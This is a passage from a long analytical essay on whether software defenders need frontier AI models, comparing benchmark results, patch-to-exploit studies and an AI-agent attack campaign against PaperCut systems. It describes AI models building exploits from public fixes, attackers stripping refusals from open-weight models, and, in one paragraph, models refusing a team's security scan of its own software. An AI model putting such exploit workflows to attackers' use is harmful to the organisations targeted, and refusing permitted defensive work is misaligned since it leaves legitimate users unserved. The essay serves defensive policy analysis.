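This also assumes that nobody adds new flaws to the program. If programmers added one new flaw between defender passes, the number of unfixed flaws would never settle below about nine. Ten passes for each new flaw would bring it down to about half a flaw. A defender therefore can't rely on a single large effort and has to keep searching at a sufficient rate.

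The example simplifies in the attacker's favour by counting a single flaw as a success. Many flaws are useless alone, and a break-in usually takes several steps that the defender may notice. A company may survive a zero-day in its web server if the intruder cannot get any further.

### More computing power or a better model?

In 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, defended publishing model weights. TIME quoted his claim that if everyone has "similar generations of models", governments and institutions with more computing power can keep bad actors with less of it in check. By this argument, defenders who have more computing power than the attacker don't need a better model.

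The example partly supports him, because with the same model, a defender who makes 100 passes is nearly safe from an attacker who makes five. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) make the related point that when models stop getting much better at a task, the companies that spend most on computing may still be able to defend against others by running more copies, or faster ones.

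But a defender has to spread its computing power across all the software it protects, while an attacker can concentrate on one part. Withers argues that the best results increasingly come from running a model for longer, so the cost of protection grows with the amount of software. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, which is why automation has tended to help defenders. That advantage could disappear if every use of the most powerful AI tools keeps costing a significant amount.

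Suppose an organisation runs 20 programs, each with 100 flaws like those in the example, and has enough computing power for 1,000 passes, or 50 per program. An attacker who makes only five passes on each program, 100 in total, has a more than 98% chance of finding at least one flaw that the defender missed, even though the defender has ten times the computing power. If the defender makes 2,000 passes instead, the attacker's chance falls to about 2%. Zuckerberg's claim therefore holds for this defender with 2,000 passes but not with 1,000. The outcome depends on how much computing power the defender has for each program it must protect, so a defender with a large total can still have too little.

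Defenders can share some of this work. When the maker of a widely used program searches it and ships a fix, every customer benefits without having to repeat the search. Withers counts this among the reasons AI could favour defence. Sharing helps less with a hospital's own network settings or software a company wrote for itself, since nobody else has a reason to check them.

Cost also weakens the case for giving defenders frontier models. Withers reports that the price of using a model of any given ability had fallen at least tenfold each year since 2020, while developers kept charging tens of dollars per million tokens of output for their most advanced models. The newest capabilities are therefore the least affordable for defenders to use everywhere. At the prices in AISI's July comparison, a defender could run DeepSeek V4-Pro on about 45 short tasks for the price of running Claude Opus 4.5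 on one. If both models can find the flaws that matter, the cheaper one protects more software for the same money. A sensible defender might use it for most systems and keep the expensive model for a few critical programs.

Defenders may also have computing power but not use it for security. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that hopeful conclusions about greater investment assume that companies actually invest. An attacker who invests something will beat a defender who invests nothing, whichever models are available. This is probably the most common way Zuckerberg's argument fails. A better model would not help, because a company that doesn't run searches with a free model is unlikely to run them with an expensive one.

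The argument also assumes that the institutions with the most computers are defenders. Hamza Tariq Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told TIME that "not all 'large actors' are benevolent" and that authoritarian states would probably use models like Meta's for their own ends. A typical company has both a weaker model and fewer computers than a hostile state. In 2024 Zuckerberg relied on the greater power of large institutions to make open models safe, but in an essay covered by Fortune (2026), he warned that the balance of power will favour such institutions over individuals if AI labs that build mainly for companies and governments take the lead.

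### Who reaches a new capability first

Attackers who use open-weight models usually have older capabilities than the best defenders. Pilz and colleagues explain this lag by noting that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of performance falls as computing power gets cheaper and training methods improve. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021.

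This progress lets more people afford a given level of performance, which the paper calls the access effect. It also lets developers build a better model on any given budget, which the paper calls the performance effect. If performance *p* is a function of the money invested *i*, so that *p* = *f*(*i*), progress raises the whole curve. A developer with a small budget will reach today's frontier some years from now, but by then a developer with a large budget will have a better model.

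If a dangerous skill appears once performance passes some threshold, the biggest spenders will normally reach it first, followed by medium-sized companies and eventually individuals. Pilz and colleagues suggest using the time in between for defence, for example by having advanced models find flaws before weaker models can exploit them. They also give reasons why the lead may shrink. Once a model does a task almost perfectly, further progress hardly helps the leader, and the others catch up. And when a developer publishes its model's weights, everyone else can skip the cost of training. Attackers can then use the best model that any rich company is willing to release, and they need money only to run it.

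In theory, finding flaws with a frontier model before attackers can find them helps once attackers' models catch up. Until then, those flaws do no harm. Suppose a new open-weight model can find three flaws that earlier open-weight models could not. If an attacker makes five passes with it before the defender has done anything, the chance of finding at least one of the flaws is 79%, the same as if the defender's model could not find them at all. If the defender has already made 50 passes with an equally good model and fixed what it found, the attacker's chance is 0.6%.

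The defender in this case needs a head start, and a better model is only one way to get it. Months of access to a closed frontier model would provide one, as would early access to an open-weight model, like the two weeks that Z.ai's security partners had with GLM-5.3. A software company with plenty of computers might complete 50 passes on the day of release, before most attackers had set the model up, but it would still have to get the fixes to its users. How long a head start defenders need depends mostly on how fast they can search for flaws and fix them.

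### Whether there is anything to fix

All of this assumes that a defender who finds a weakness can remove it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines when that is true. The paper followed OpenAI's 2019 decision to delay publishing the weights of its text generator GPT-2. Critics of the delay borrowed an argument from computer security, where researchers usually publish the flaws they find after giving the software's maker time to fix them. Shevlane and Dafoe asked whether that argument applies to other fields.

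How much publishing something helps attackers depends on whether they can use it and whether they would have got it anyway. Those who gain most are skilled enough to apply the knowledge but could not have produced it themselves. The paper calls this range of skill the "Goldilocks zone". For model weights, it means people who can run a large model but could not afford to train one. The most advanced state hackers may gain little because they already have good tools. Defenders also have a Goldilocks zone, and a small utility with no technical staff falls below it.

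Defense also depends on how many people start working on a solution, whether a good solution exists and how hard it is to spread. Software does well on these points. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and many programs update themselves over the internet. Physical locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from any ordinary key to the same building, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system, one building at a time.

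Many of the weaknesses that AI exploits are harder to repair than software flaws. Shevlane and Dafoe describe criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive by phone. The fraud worked because people recognise each other by voice, and a software patch can't change that. They tentatively conclude that openness about AI research improves security less than openness about software flaws.

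In some fields a better model might not be enough either. Plans for a uranium centrifuge don't help anyone build a better bunker, and decades of work have produced no vaccine for some viruses, such as HIV. Pilz and colleagues suggest that even a very capable protein model might not find cures for toxic agents designed with a somewhat weaker one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that developing AI to counter such threats may also speed up attacks, and cites one study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity. In cases like these the defender may need a very large lead, or no lead may be enough, and the defender has to keep the capability away from attackers or rely on protection that does not come from a model.

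### When parity is enough

A defender with a model no better than the attacker's can expect to withstand attacks on software flaws if four conditions hold.

- The defender's models can find the flaws that the attacker's model can find. Running the same open-weight model largely ensures this, unless the attacker has improved it in private.
- The defender searches and repairs before the attacker strikes. With a newly released model, that may mean within days.
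- The defender can afford enough searching for everything the attacker might choose to attack, including code that programmers have only just written.
- A repair exists, it stops all later attempts to use the flaw, and it reaches the people who need it.

A better model helps with the first condition, and early access to one helps with the second. A better model does little for the other two, and one that costs more to run makes the third harder to meet. Anyone arguing that defenders need frontier AI therefore has to show that defenders are failing because their models miss things or get to them too late. If they are failing for lack of money, staff or working repairs, having a more capable model than the attacker won't solve the problem.

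Defenders can also make up for an equal or weaker model with measures that need no AI. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models intruders who must get past several layers of defence undetected. The chance of a breach depends heavily on how fast detection is compared with the attack. If an intruder has a 50% chance of passing each of ten layers unseen, about one attempt in 1,000 succeeds. If AI raises that chance to 60%, about six in 1,000 succeed, and three or four more similar layers would bring the rate back to about one in 1,000. Defenders can also slow an intruder by requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting how fast data can leave the network or locking accounts after failed logins. Attackers have no such control over the defender's speed, and many already move slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

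## Do defenders need frontier models to find software flaws?

Defenders can find many serious flaws with open-weight models. Frontier models find more, and their advantage is largest in building exploits, which defenders need to do less often than attackers. The most impressive results so far came from Mythos Preview in the spring of 2026. About four months later, an open-weight model came close to it on some tests, so for flaws of that difficulty the frontier model mainly gave defenders a head start.

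After finding a flaw, defenders have to confirm that it is real, judge how urgent it is, write a fix and check that the fix works. A model may do well at one of these tasks and badly at another. Much of the evidence comes from companies that sell AI models or security tools and have a financial interest in the results.

### What automated systems could do in 2025

From 2023 to 2025, the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge. According to *SoK* (2026), an academic review of the contest, teams had to build systems that used language models to find and patch flaws in real C and Java programs without human help. The organisers planted most of the flaws so that they could score the results.

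In the August 2025 final, seven teams' systems together found 54 planted flaws in 63 challenges and patched 43, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care*. DARPA reports these results as 86% found and 68% patched, up from 37% and 25% in the semifinal a year earlier. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* gives 77% and 61% because it counts 70 planted flaws. Each completed task cost about $152 on average. The teams spent $359,000 in total, only $82,000 of it on language models.

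The systems also found 18 real flaws that the organisers had not planted. After the final, DARPA paid the teams to search important open-source software, and by March 2026 they had found 83 more, Cybersecurity Dive reported.

The finalists did this with the language models of mid-2025. The open-weight GLM-5.2 matched closed models from February 2026 in AISI's tests of short hacking tasks, so defenders can now download a model that is probably better than any the finalists had.

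### What Mythos Preview found

In Project Glasswing, Anthropic and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report dated 22 May, says the partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Several partners said they were finding flaws more than ten times as fast as before. The internet company Cloudflare found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers.

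Anthropic says it used Mythos Preview to search over 1,000 open-source projects. The model flagged 23,019 possible flaws and rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 90.6% were real.

The security writer Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls it "just not true" that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and he criticises Anthropic for withholding the details. His post doesn't include a test. Anthropic says it can't publish details of unfixed flaws without endangering users. But its report doesn't compare Mythos with a cheaper model searching the same code for the same length of time, so the totals can't show how much of the success was due to Mythos.

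The results for the Firefox browser come closer to such a comparison. Its maker, Mozilla, typically fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, but it fixed 60 to 70 a month in February and March 2026 and 423 in April. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Mythos Preview found 271 of the flaws fixed in Firefox 150, including 180 of high severity. The flaws Mozilla has made public include one that was 15 years old and another that was 20. Some were in code that Mozilla and outside researchers had tested extensively by fuzzing, which is feeding a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see what makes it crash.

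Anthropic points out that 271 is more than ten times the number Opus 4.6 had found for the release two versions earlier. But Mozilla had changed its harness as well as its model, and it credits both the harness and the better models for the increase. It built its own harness only after fixing the first flaws that Anthropic sent in February. Opus 4.6 had already found many unknown flaws in small trials of the new harness. In April, about 37 of the fixes were for flaws that other models had found with the same system. Mozilla doesn't say how long it ran each model, so these figures don't show how many of the 271 flaws Opus 4.6 would have found in a longer search.

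### Small models that knew where to look

Aisle, a company that sells a system for finding and fixing software flaws, ran the best-known test used to argue that defenders don't need frontier models. Its product works with many models, so Aisle benefits if customers believe that the choice of model matters little. Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* describes how the company took flaws that Anthropic had showcased and gave the relevant code to small or cheap models, most of them open-weight.

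One was a 17-year-old flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that lets an outsider take complete control of a machine running its file-sharing service. All eight models found it. The smallest uses 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens.

A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a related system, was much harder to find because a model had to identify that a very large difference between two numbers could make the program's comparisons contradict each other. The open-weight GPT-OSS-120b explained the whole flaw, and Kimi K2 explained much of it. Another model, Qwen3 32B, rated the FreeBSD flaw correctly but classified the OpenBSD code as safe.

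The models in these tests did not have to search for the faulty code. Aisle had picked out the faulty function and told them some facts about how the program used it, whereas Mythos Preview had to find the same function among many thousands of harmless ones. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes this its main objection. Fort acknowledges that the tests were narrow, but argues that a good harness can isolate suspicious code in the same way and that cheap models can then check all of it.

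That plan works only if the models can also recognise harmless code. Aisle gave six of the models both the faulty FreeBSD function and the repaired version, three times each. All six found the flaw in the faulty version every time. But three of them also reported a flaw in the repaired version every time, and only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all its runs. Suppose a program has 10,000 functions and ten of them are faulty. A model that catches all ten but wrongly flags 5% of the rest will produce about 500 false alarms that somebody has to sort through.

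In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort reports that Aisle's commercial product found three more flaws in FreeBSD after Anthropic had finished searching there. When the critical essay's author questioned Aisle's evidence, Fort replied in the comments on LessWrong that people should judge the company by such discoveries and not by its small tests, which he called "toy experiments". The discoveries show that Mythos had missed some flaws, but they don't show that open-weight models are enough, because Aisle has used a range of models in its product, including Anthropic's.

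### Comparing models on the same flaws

Semgrep, which sells tools for scanning code, tested whether models could find a common mistake in web applications, where the application shows a user's records without checking that the person asking has permission to see them. A customer might change a number in a web address and see somebody else's account. Because the mistake is a missing check, no single line of the code looks dangerous.

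Semgrep scored the models by *precision*, the share of reported flaws that are real, and *recall*, the share of real flaws that the model reports. It combined these in a score called F1:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The F1 score is low if either precision or recall is very low, even if the other is perfect. A model therefore scores poorly if it reports only one high-confidence flaw (very low recall) or reports everything (very low precision).

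In June, Semgrep's *We have Mythos at Home* (2026) gave GLM-5.2 an F1 of 39%. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, scored 37% with Opus 4.6 and 28% with newer versions of Opus. Semgrep stressed that this was a single run on one kind of flaw. By August, however, Semgrep's *GLM-5.3 delivers Opus 4.8-level cybersecurity results* (2026) put GLM-5.2 at 26.8%, far behind the new Claude Opus 5.

| Model | Weights | Precision | Recall | F1 | Cost per real flaw found |
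|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | closed | 74.1% | 58.8% | 65.6% | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | closed | 78.8% | 34.5% | 48.0% | $0.08 |
| Kimi K3 | open | 76.3% | 24.4% | 36.9% | $0.33 |
| GLM-5.2 | open | 82.6% | 16.0% | 26.8% | $0.23 |
| GLM-5.3 | open | 81.6% | 13.9% | 23.8% | $0.15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 68.0% | 14.3% | 23.6% | $1.04 |

The open-weight models were usually right when they reported a flaw, but they missed most of the flaws. Opus 5 found more than four times as many flaws as GLM-5.3. This comparison supports using a frontier model better than the Glasswing totals do, because every model had the same code and instructions. Open-weight models weren't always cheaper. GPT-5.6 Luna, a closed model, cost about half as much per real flaw as GLM-5.3 and found more than twice as many.

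Running a weaker model repeatedly makes up for only part of the difference between it and a stronger one. For *Grounded or Gamed?* (2026), a July audit of the benchmark, Semgrep ran five models five times each on the hardest application, which had 27 known flaws. GLM-5.2 found 14% of them in an average run and 22% across all five runs combined. If the flaws had been equally hard to find and the runs independent, five runs would have found about 53%.

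The audit also shows how much the models' findings overlap. Kimi K2.7, an open-weight model, found seven of the 27 flaws over its five runs. All five models together, including Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, found eight. A defender who had used only Kimi and fixed what it found would have left one flaw for an attacker using all five to find. All five models missed the other 19 flaws, of which Semgrep's own product found only two.

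On this application, a defender with the same generation of models as the attackers was fairly well protected, even though most of the flaws remained. The defender is in danger when attackers get better models. Semgrep published the audit before it tested Opus 5, so we don't know how many of the 19 flaws Opus 5 would find. Models have varied more in other tests. Lebovic found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.1, run together, matched Opus 4.7 on his ten simulated break-ins.

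Another security company, Hacktron, tested eight models in the same harness. The test, reported in *Open-Weight Models Are Catching Up* (Pedhapati, Jaiswal and Maini), used 15 flaws from Fider, an application for collecting customer feedback. Fider's developers published the fixes after the models' stated training cutoffs, and the models had no internet access, so they were unlikely to have seen the answers. An OpenAI model won, and Hacktron says on its website that OpenAI is using Hacktron to look for flaws in OpenAI's own systems.

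GPT-5.5 found 11 of the 15 flaws and scored 89% when Hacktron weighted the flaws by severity. DeepSeek V4 found eight and scored 69%. GLM-5.2 found seven and scored 60%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 46%. Hacktron suspects that safeguards or too much second-guessing may have lowered Opus's score. GPT-5.5 found all seven of the most serious flaws, and DeepSeek V4 found six. But no open-weight model found one critical flaw, which let an attacker take over an account without logging in. Only GPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash found it.

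Z.ai has published evidence that an open-weight model can search for software flaws on a large scale. According to eWeek, its public ledger lists 2,436 flaws in 269 open-source projects. Anthropic's search with Mythos Preview covered nearly four times as many projects and reported more than nine times as many flaws. The comparison is weak evidence of which model is better, because Z.ai compiled its own count and the two companies may have searched with very different amounts of effort.

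### How much the harness adds

In Hacktron's test, GPT-5.5 scored 49% in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and 89% in Hacktron's harness. The open-weight models DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 both scored above 49% in Hacktron's harness. A defender could therefore gain more from a better harness than from replacing a good open-weight model with a frontier one. However, Hacktron sells the harness and has measured the difference on only one small application.

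Semgrep reported similar results in June. Its harness lists all the places where users can request data and directs the model to each of them. GPT-5.5 scored 61% with the harness and 20% without it. Mozilla's harness runs many copies of a model in parallel and assigns each a file. The surrounding system removes duplicates and passes the remaining reports to the engineers responsible.

A good harness can make even a very small model useful. The security firm SRLabs searched two applications for flaws with an open-weight model running on a Mac laptop. SRLabs' *Beyond Fable* says that the model reported about as many flaws as Opus 4.6 and the open-weight GLM-5, including some that only it reported. However, more of its reports may be false alarms. SRLabs concluded that local models work best alongside frontier models.

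Other attempts with small models have failed. Provos's *Finding Zero-Days with Any Model* describes a harness that can use models from different developers. In APNIC's version of the article (2026), he says that a small model for ordinary workstations could not complete the process, so he used GLM 5.1 on Z.ai's servers. Relying on an outside server would remove one of the main advantages of open weights for a company that can't send its code outside.

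Harnesses may matter less as models improve. PentesterLab (2026), a security training company, reported in August that the security firm Winfunc was removing parts of its harness because newer models could do more of the reasoning themselves. In Semgrep's tests, Opus 5 with a guided prompt scored higher in August than GPT-5.5 had in Semgrep's specialised harness in June. But Winfunc still needed its harness to assign work, remove duplicates and check results.

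Attackers can build harnesses too, but defenders have the advantage of knowing how their software should behave, and they often already have tests for it. Mozilla built its harness on the fuzzing system it had used for years. A small company without such a system would have to build or buy one, whichever model it chose.

### Confirming and ranking flaws

A model can report a flaw in seconds, but a person may need hours to find out that the report is wrong. Mozilla had this problem when it tried GPT-4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which only read the code and raised too many false alarms. In Mozilla's current harness, the model has to write and run a test. A test that makes Firefox misuse its memory is good evidence of a real flaw, and the harness discards suspected flaws that the model can't reproduce.

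Such a test is much easier to write than a full exploit. An exploit has to turn the memory error into control of the program and get past the program's other protections, often by combining several flaws. Mozilla usually doesn't build exploits. It assumes that an attacker could exploit any serious memory error with enough effort, and uses the time saved to find and fix more flaws.

Open-weight models are closest to the frontier at finding flaws, which is easier than building exploits. On CyberGym, where a model has to produce an input that triggers a known flaw, the open-weight GLM-5.3 scored 84.5%, slightly above the 83.8% that eWeek reports for Anthropic's Mythos 5. On ExploitBench, which tests exploit building, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Mythos 5 scored 78.0%. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 completed 130 tasks in the time allowed and Mythos 5 completed 247. The other scores come from Z.ai's announcement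 of GLM-5.3.

Cloudflare noticed a similar difference. In a passage quoted by the newsletter writer ndurner, the company says that other frontier models in its harness would identify a bug and explain why it mattered, but stop before showing whether an attacker could exploit it. Mythos Preview could show that. In Aisle's tests, the small models suggested plausible ways to exploit the FreeBSD flaw, but none proposed Mythos's method, which delivered the attack in 15 pieces. Aisle had not given them tools to test their suggestions.

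Defenders can also confirm flaws in other ways. Cloudflare has separate AI agents try to disprove each finding. Provos used Opus 4.6 to confirm the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which he had added in 1998. With some guidance from him, the model built a small testing program, found that the crash depended on a difference of two numbers out of 4.3 billion, and then crashed a complete copy of OpenBSD. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, so a defender might be able to do this with an open-weight model, but Provos did not try one.

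Exploits are more useful for deciding what to fix first, because a working exploit is stronger evidence that a flaw is urgent than a model's severity rating. Mythos Preview's severity ratings alone were not a reliable way to rank flaws. People checked 1,752 open-source flaws that it had rated high or critical, and only 62.4% deserved such a rating. The frontier models' advantage therefore helps most when maintainers have more flaws than they can fix. Mozilla, which had over 100 people contributing code to the effort, could manage without exploits more easily than a project with two volunteers.

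### Writing and testing the fix

Automated systems could already write many fixes in 2025, but their success depended on the programming language. In the AI Cyber Challenge final, the systems took 45 minutes on average to write a patch. CyberScoop reported that they fixed 11 of the 12 real flaws they found in Java programs but none of the six in C. Programs in C manage memory more directly, so a small change can cause a new error elsewhere.

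Defenders have since written many fixes with closed models less capable than Mythos. Anthropic reports that customers used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. In the open-source search, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 high or critical flaws Anthropic had reported to them. Many of the reports were less than 90 days old, the usual time finders give maintainers before publishing a flaw. Anthropic explains that the companies were fixing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Some volunteers had asked Anthropic to slow down, and a better model for finding flaws would have added to their backlog.

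Open-weight models may be weaker at writing fixes than at finding flaws. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6 on software-engineering tasks that neither model could have seen in training. Opus 4.6, a closed model that defenders have had since February 2026, is therefore probably better than GLM-5.2 at writing fixes, and defenders would still have it if developers stopped training stronger models.

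To test a fix, a defender can rerun the input that triggered the flaw, then run the program's ordinary tests to check that nothing else has broken. This requires a good set of tests more than an advanced model. A model can also review the repaired code, although most of the small models in Aisle's trial were bad at recognising a fix. Newer open-weight models did better in Semgrep's July audit. When Semgrep repaired flaws that GLM-5.2, Kimi K2.7 and MiniMax M3 had found, the models stopped reporting them.

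### Must defenders teach AI to attack?

Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) argue in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* that defenders must build AI agents that can carry out attacks, not just find flaws. They say that because skilled hackers are scarce, criminals have usually either concentrated on a few valuable targets or sent the same simple attack to everyone. An AI agent, they argue, can adapt its attack to each of thousands of victims, and the attacks can be profitable even if most of them fail.

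The paper argues that developers can't prevent this by making models safer. Filtering the training data does not remove a model's general ability to reason about code, and attackers can strip an open-weight model of its refusals. Ordinary tools for detecting flaws don't show defenders which flaws attackers are likely to use or how they would combine them, so defenders need agents that attack copies of their systems first.

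Zhuo and colleagues propose better tests of every stage of an attack, and agents that learn by practising in simulated networks instead of following fixed instructions. They would keep the most dangerous agents inside closely monitored test environments. Developers would then use those agents' findings to train other models that only detect and repair flaws, and release these models to everyone.

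The paper considers several objections. Good data on real attacks is scarce, and current agents use specialist security tools poorly. Criminals may avoid AI because it is unreliable, and progress may stall. In response, the paper argues that attackers have often adopted cheap tools before they worked well, and that today's models already strain existing defences. Some of its evidence is out of date. The best CyberGym score it listed in February was 28.9%, about a third of what Z.ai later reported for GLM-5.3. The higher score supports the paper's warning about attackers, but a more capable open-weight model would also give defenders a much better starting point for an offensive agent.

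Mozilla's experience with Firefox gives some support to the idea that defenders can learn from attacks. In its logs, Mozilla saw the models repeatedly try to escape the browser's protections by a method that human researchers had used before. The attempts failed because Mozilla had redesigned that part of the browser, so its engineers learned that the redesign worked. They didn't need a complete exploit to learn this, and a list of flaws would not have shown it.

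Most of Zhuo and colleagues' proposal requires an unrestricted model more than a frontier one, because an agent that refuses to attack is useless for it, however capable. Models can refuse even ordinary defensive work. *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused when its author's team asked for a security scan of the team's own software. The practice in simulated networks also requires changing the model's weights, which defenders can do themselves if the model is open-weight but depend on the developer for if it is closed.

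The authors want defenders to master "frontier offensive AI capabilities" before attackers do. A defender can predict what criminals can do with an open-weight model that is already public by downloading the same model and training it to attack. But predicting what they will be able to do with next year's open-weight model requires a more capable model now, with its refusals switched off. Frontier restraint would reduce that advance warning if it held back closed models while open-weight ones kept improving. If it held back both, defenders would have fewer new attacker capabilities to predict.

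## Does a better model help if fixes reach users too slowly?

A frontier model can find a flaw and help write the fix, but it can't protect people who haven't installed the fix. Their risk usually grows once the fix is public, because attackers can use it to identify the flaw. By autumn 2026, open-weight models could do this cheaply, often before the update reached users. Once a fix is public, defenders mostly need faster updates, ways to contain attacks, and money.

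### How a fix gives the flaw away

A fix usually changes only a small part of a program. An attacker can compare the old and new versions, work out what was wrong from what changed, and so find the N-day without searching the whole program.

How early attackers can start depends on the software. Developers of open-source programs such as Firefox publish each change to the code, often days or weeks before the release that contains it, so attackers can start before any user can update. The source code of Windows is secret, so attackers must wait for the update and then compare the compiled programs from before and after it, which are much harder to read than source code.

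This work used to take rare skills and a lot of time. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, note that the WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the fix for the flaw it used. A public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw from 2023, took about two weeks. In 2020, the security company Mandiant studied 25 N-days and found that attackers had taken a month or more to exploit 16 of them. An organisation that updated within a couple of weeks therefore often did so before attackers could exploit the flaw.

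When a frontier model helps defenders find more flaws, they release more fixes, which give attackers more clues about the flaws in unpatched software. Mozilla's 423 security fixes in April 2026 protected everyone who updated Firefox, but attackers could also use them to find flaws in older versions.

Whether people who update late end up worse off depends on what attackers would have found by themselves. If attackers would never have found a flaw, the fix creates a danger these users wouldn't otherwise have faced. If attackers would have found it four months later with the next open-weight model, the fix only brings the danger forward, and it also gives users a way to protect themselves. Nobody knows how many flaws attackers would never have found, but the number shrinks as their models improve.

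### Turning fixes into exploits

Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, gave six Claude models 18 fixes for Firefox's JavaScript engine. The models saw the changed code and had working copies of the engine from before and after each fix, but no internet access. A model first had to crash the unfixed engine but not the fixed one, to show that it had found the right flaw. It then had to turn the crash into an exploit that could read a file that the engine normally can't access.

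Mythos Preview triggered the crash for 14 of the 18 flaws and built an exploit for eight. It finished its first exploit in just under an hour and all eight in roughly 12 hours. When it finished the first, the release containing the fix was still 18 days away. Opus 4.8 triggered 11 crashes but built only two exploits, and Opus 4.6 built one exploit. The median fix in the test took 19 days to get from Mozilla's public code into a release, which is fast for the industry.

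Mythos Preview was clearly the best of these models, but an attacker may need only one exploit, so the quality of the attacker's model matters less when there are more fixes to choose from. The table below applies the success rates from the test to different numbers of fixes, assuming for simplicity that each fix gives the attacker an independent chance of success.

| Model | Exploits in the test | Chance of at least one exploit from 5 fixes | From 20 fixes | From 60 fixes |
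|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8 of 18 | 95% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 of 18 | 45% | 91% | 99.9% |
| Opus 4.6 | 1 of 18 | 25% | 68% | 97% |

By February 2026 Mozilla was fixing at least 60 flaws a month. If the same rates held for the rest of the browser, which they may not, even Opus 4.6 would nearly always have found something usable in a month's fixes. So when a frontier model multiplies the number of fixes, a weaker model is enough for an attacker.

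The Windows part of the study covered 21 flaws that let a user with few rights take full control of a machine. Without source code, Mythos Preview crashed the system with 18 of them and gained full control with eight, at about $2,000 per success. No other model gained full control, although Opus 4.8 came close. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to lead to attacks, but Mythos Preview crashed the system with 13 of those. An administrator who relied on the ratings to decide which updates could wait might have delayed the wrong ones.

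Microsoft's managed update service, Windows Autopatch, typically takes seven days to offer a fix to 90% of an organisation's machines and forces a restart only on day 11. Xiao and colleagues calculate that Mythos Preview would have finished all eight exploits before any machine received the update.

These tests made the attacker's job easier in some ways. Anthropic switched off its models' safeguards, and the Firefox test used the JavaScript engine alone, without the browser's other protections. An attacker with a working exploit still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

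Epoch AI's experiment in the autumn tested the open-weight model GLM-5.3 against the complete Firefox browser. Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) report in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* that the model built web pages that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited them with Firefox. It succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, using only information that was public when each version came out. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. The model had up to 48 hours, and its fastest attempt took 12.

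Even people who installed each Firefox update on the day it came out were open to attack, because Mozilla had already published some of the fixes meant for the next update. Only the developer can close this part of the patch gap.

The $1,000 price excludes preparation. Epoch AI spent more than $100,000 on the Firefox work in total, including preliminary tests and building a realistic offline environment. The published fixes weren't always enough, because all the attacks on the most recent versions also needed a second, unpublished flaw to get past Firefox's other protections. Mozilla fixed that flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it, which should make similar attacks harder. A better model might have helped Mozilla find the second flaw earlier, but so might a longer search with GLM-5.3.

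Similar attacks on Google's Chrome failed, although Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on computing for them too. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because attacks with better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about how open models affect the overall balance between attack and defence.

Both browsers now release updates every week. If fixes become public evenly through the week and go out with the next release, about five in seven would be public before that release for longer than the two days GLM-5.3 had in Epoch AI's test.

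### The attacks of autumn 2026

PaperCut sells software that schools and offices use to manage printing. On 27 August it released emergency fixes for two flaws that attackers were already exploiting, according to SC Media. GreyNoise, a company that observes attacks through a network of sensors, followed one attacker who began four days later. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, downloaded the versions from before and after the fix and used AI to compare them and build exploits. Just under four hours after starting, the attacker broke into a real organisation for the first time.

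Over the next two days, hundreds of AI agents broke into at least 440 PaperCut systems belonging to 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. At one point they got into 11 organisations in 26 seconds. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, which draws on the attacker's own files, adds that AI helped manage the campaign as well as write the code.

The agents ran in OpenAI's Codex but used a DeepSeek model. GreyNoise doesn't say which version, or whether the attacker ran it privately or through a service. In July, AISI had found DeepSeek V4-Pro well behind the best closed models, so the campaign probably didn't require frontier ability.

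Organisations that installed the fix within four days had closed the hole this attacker used, though somebody else might have got in earlier. For the others, a better model would have made little difference by then. One might have helped if PaperCut had used it to find the flaws before attackers did.

The attacker gained control of the whole network at only 12 organisations. Good defences are only part of the reason the number is low; the attacker also didn't follow up every break-in straight away. One route to full control used flaws catalogued in 2021 that the victims had still not patched.

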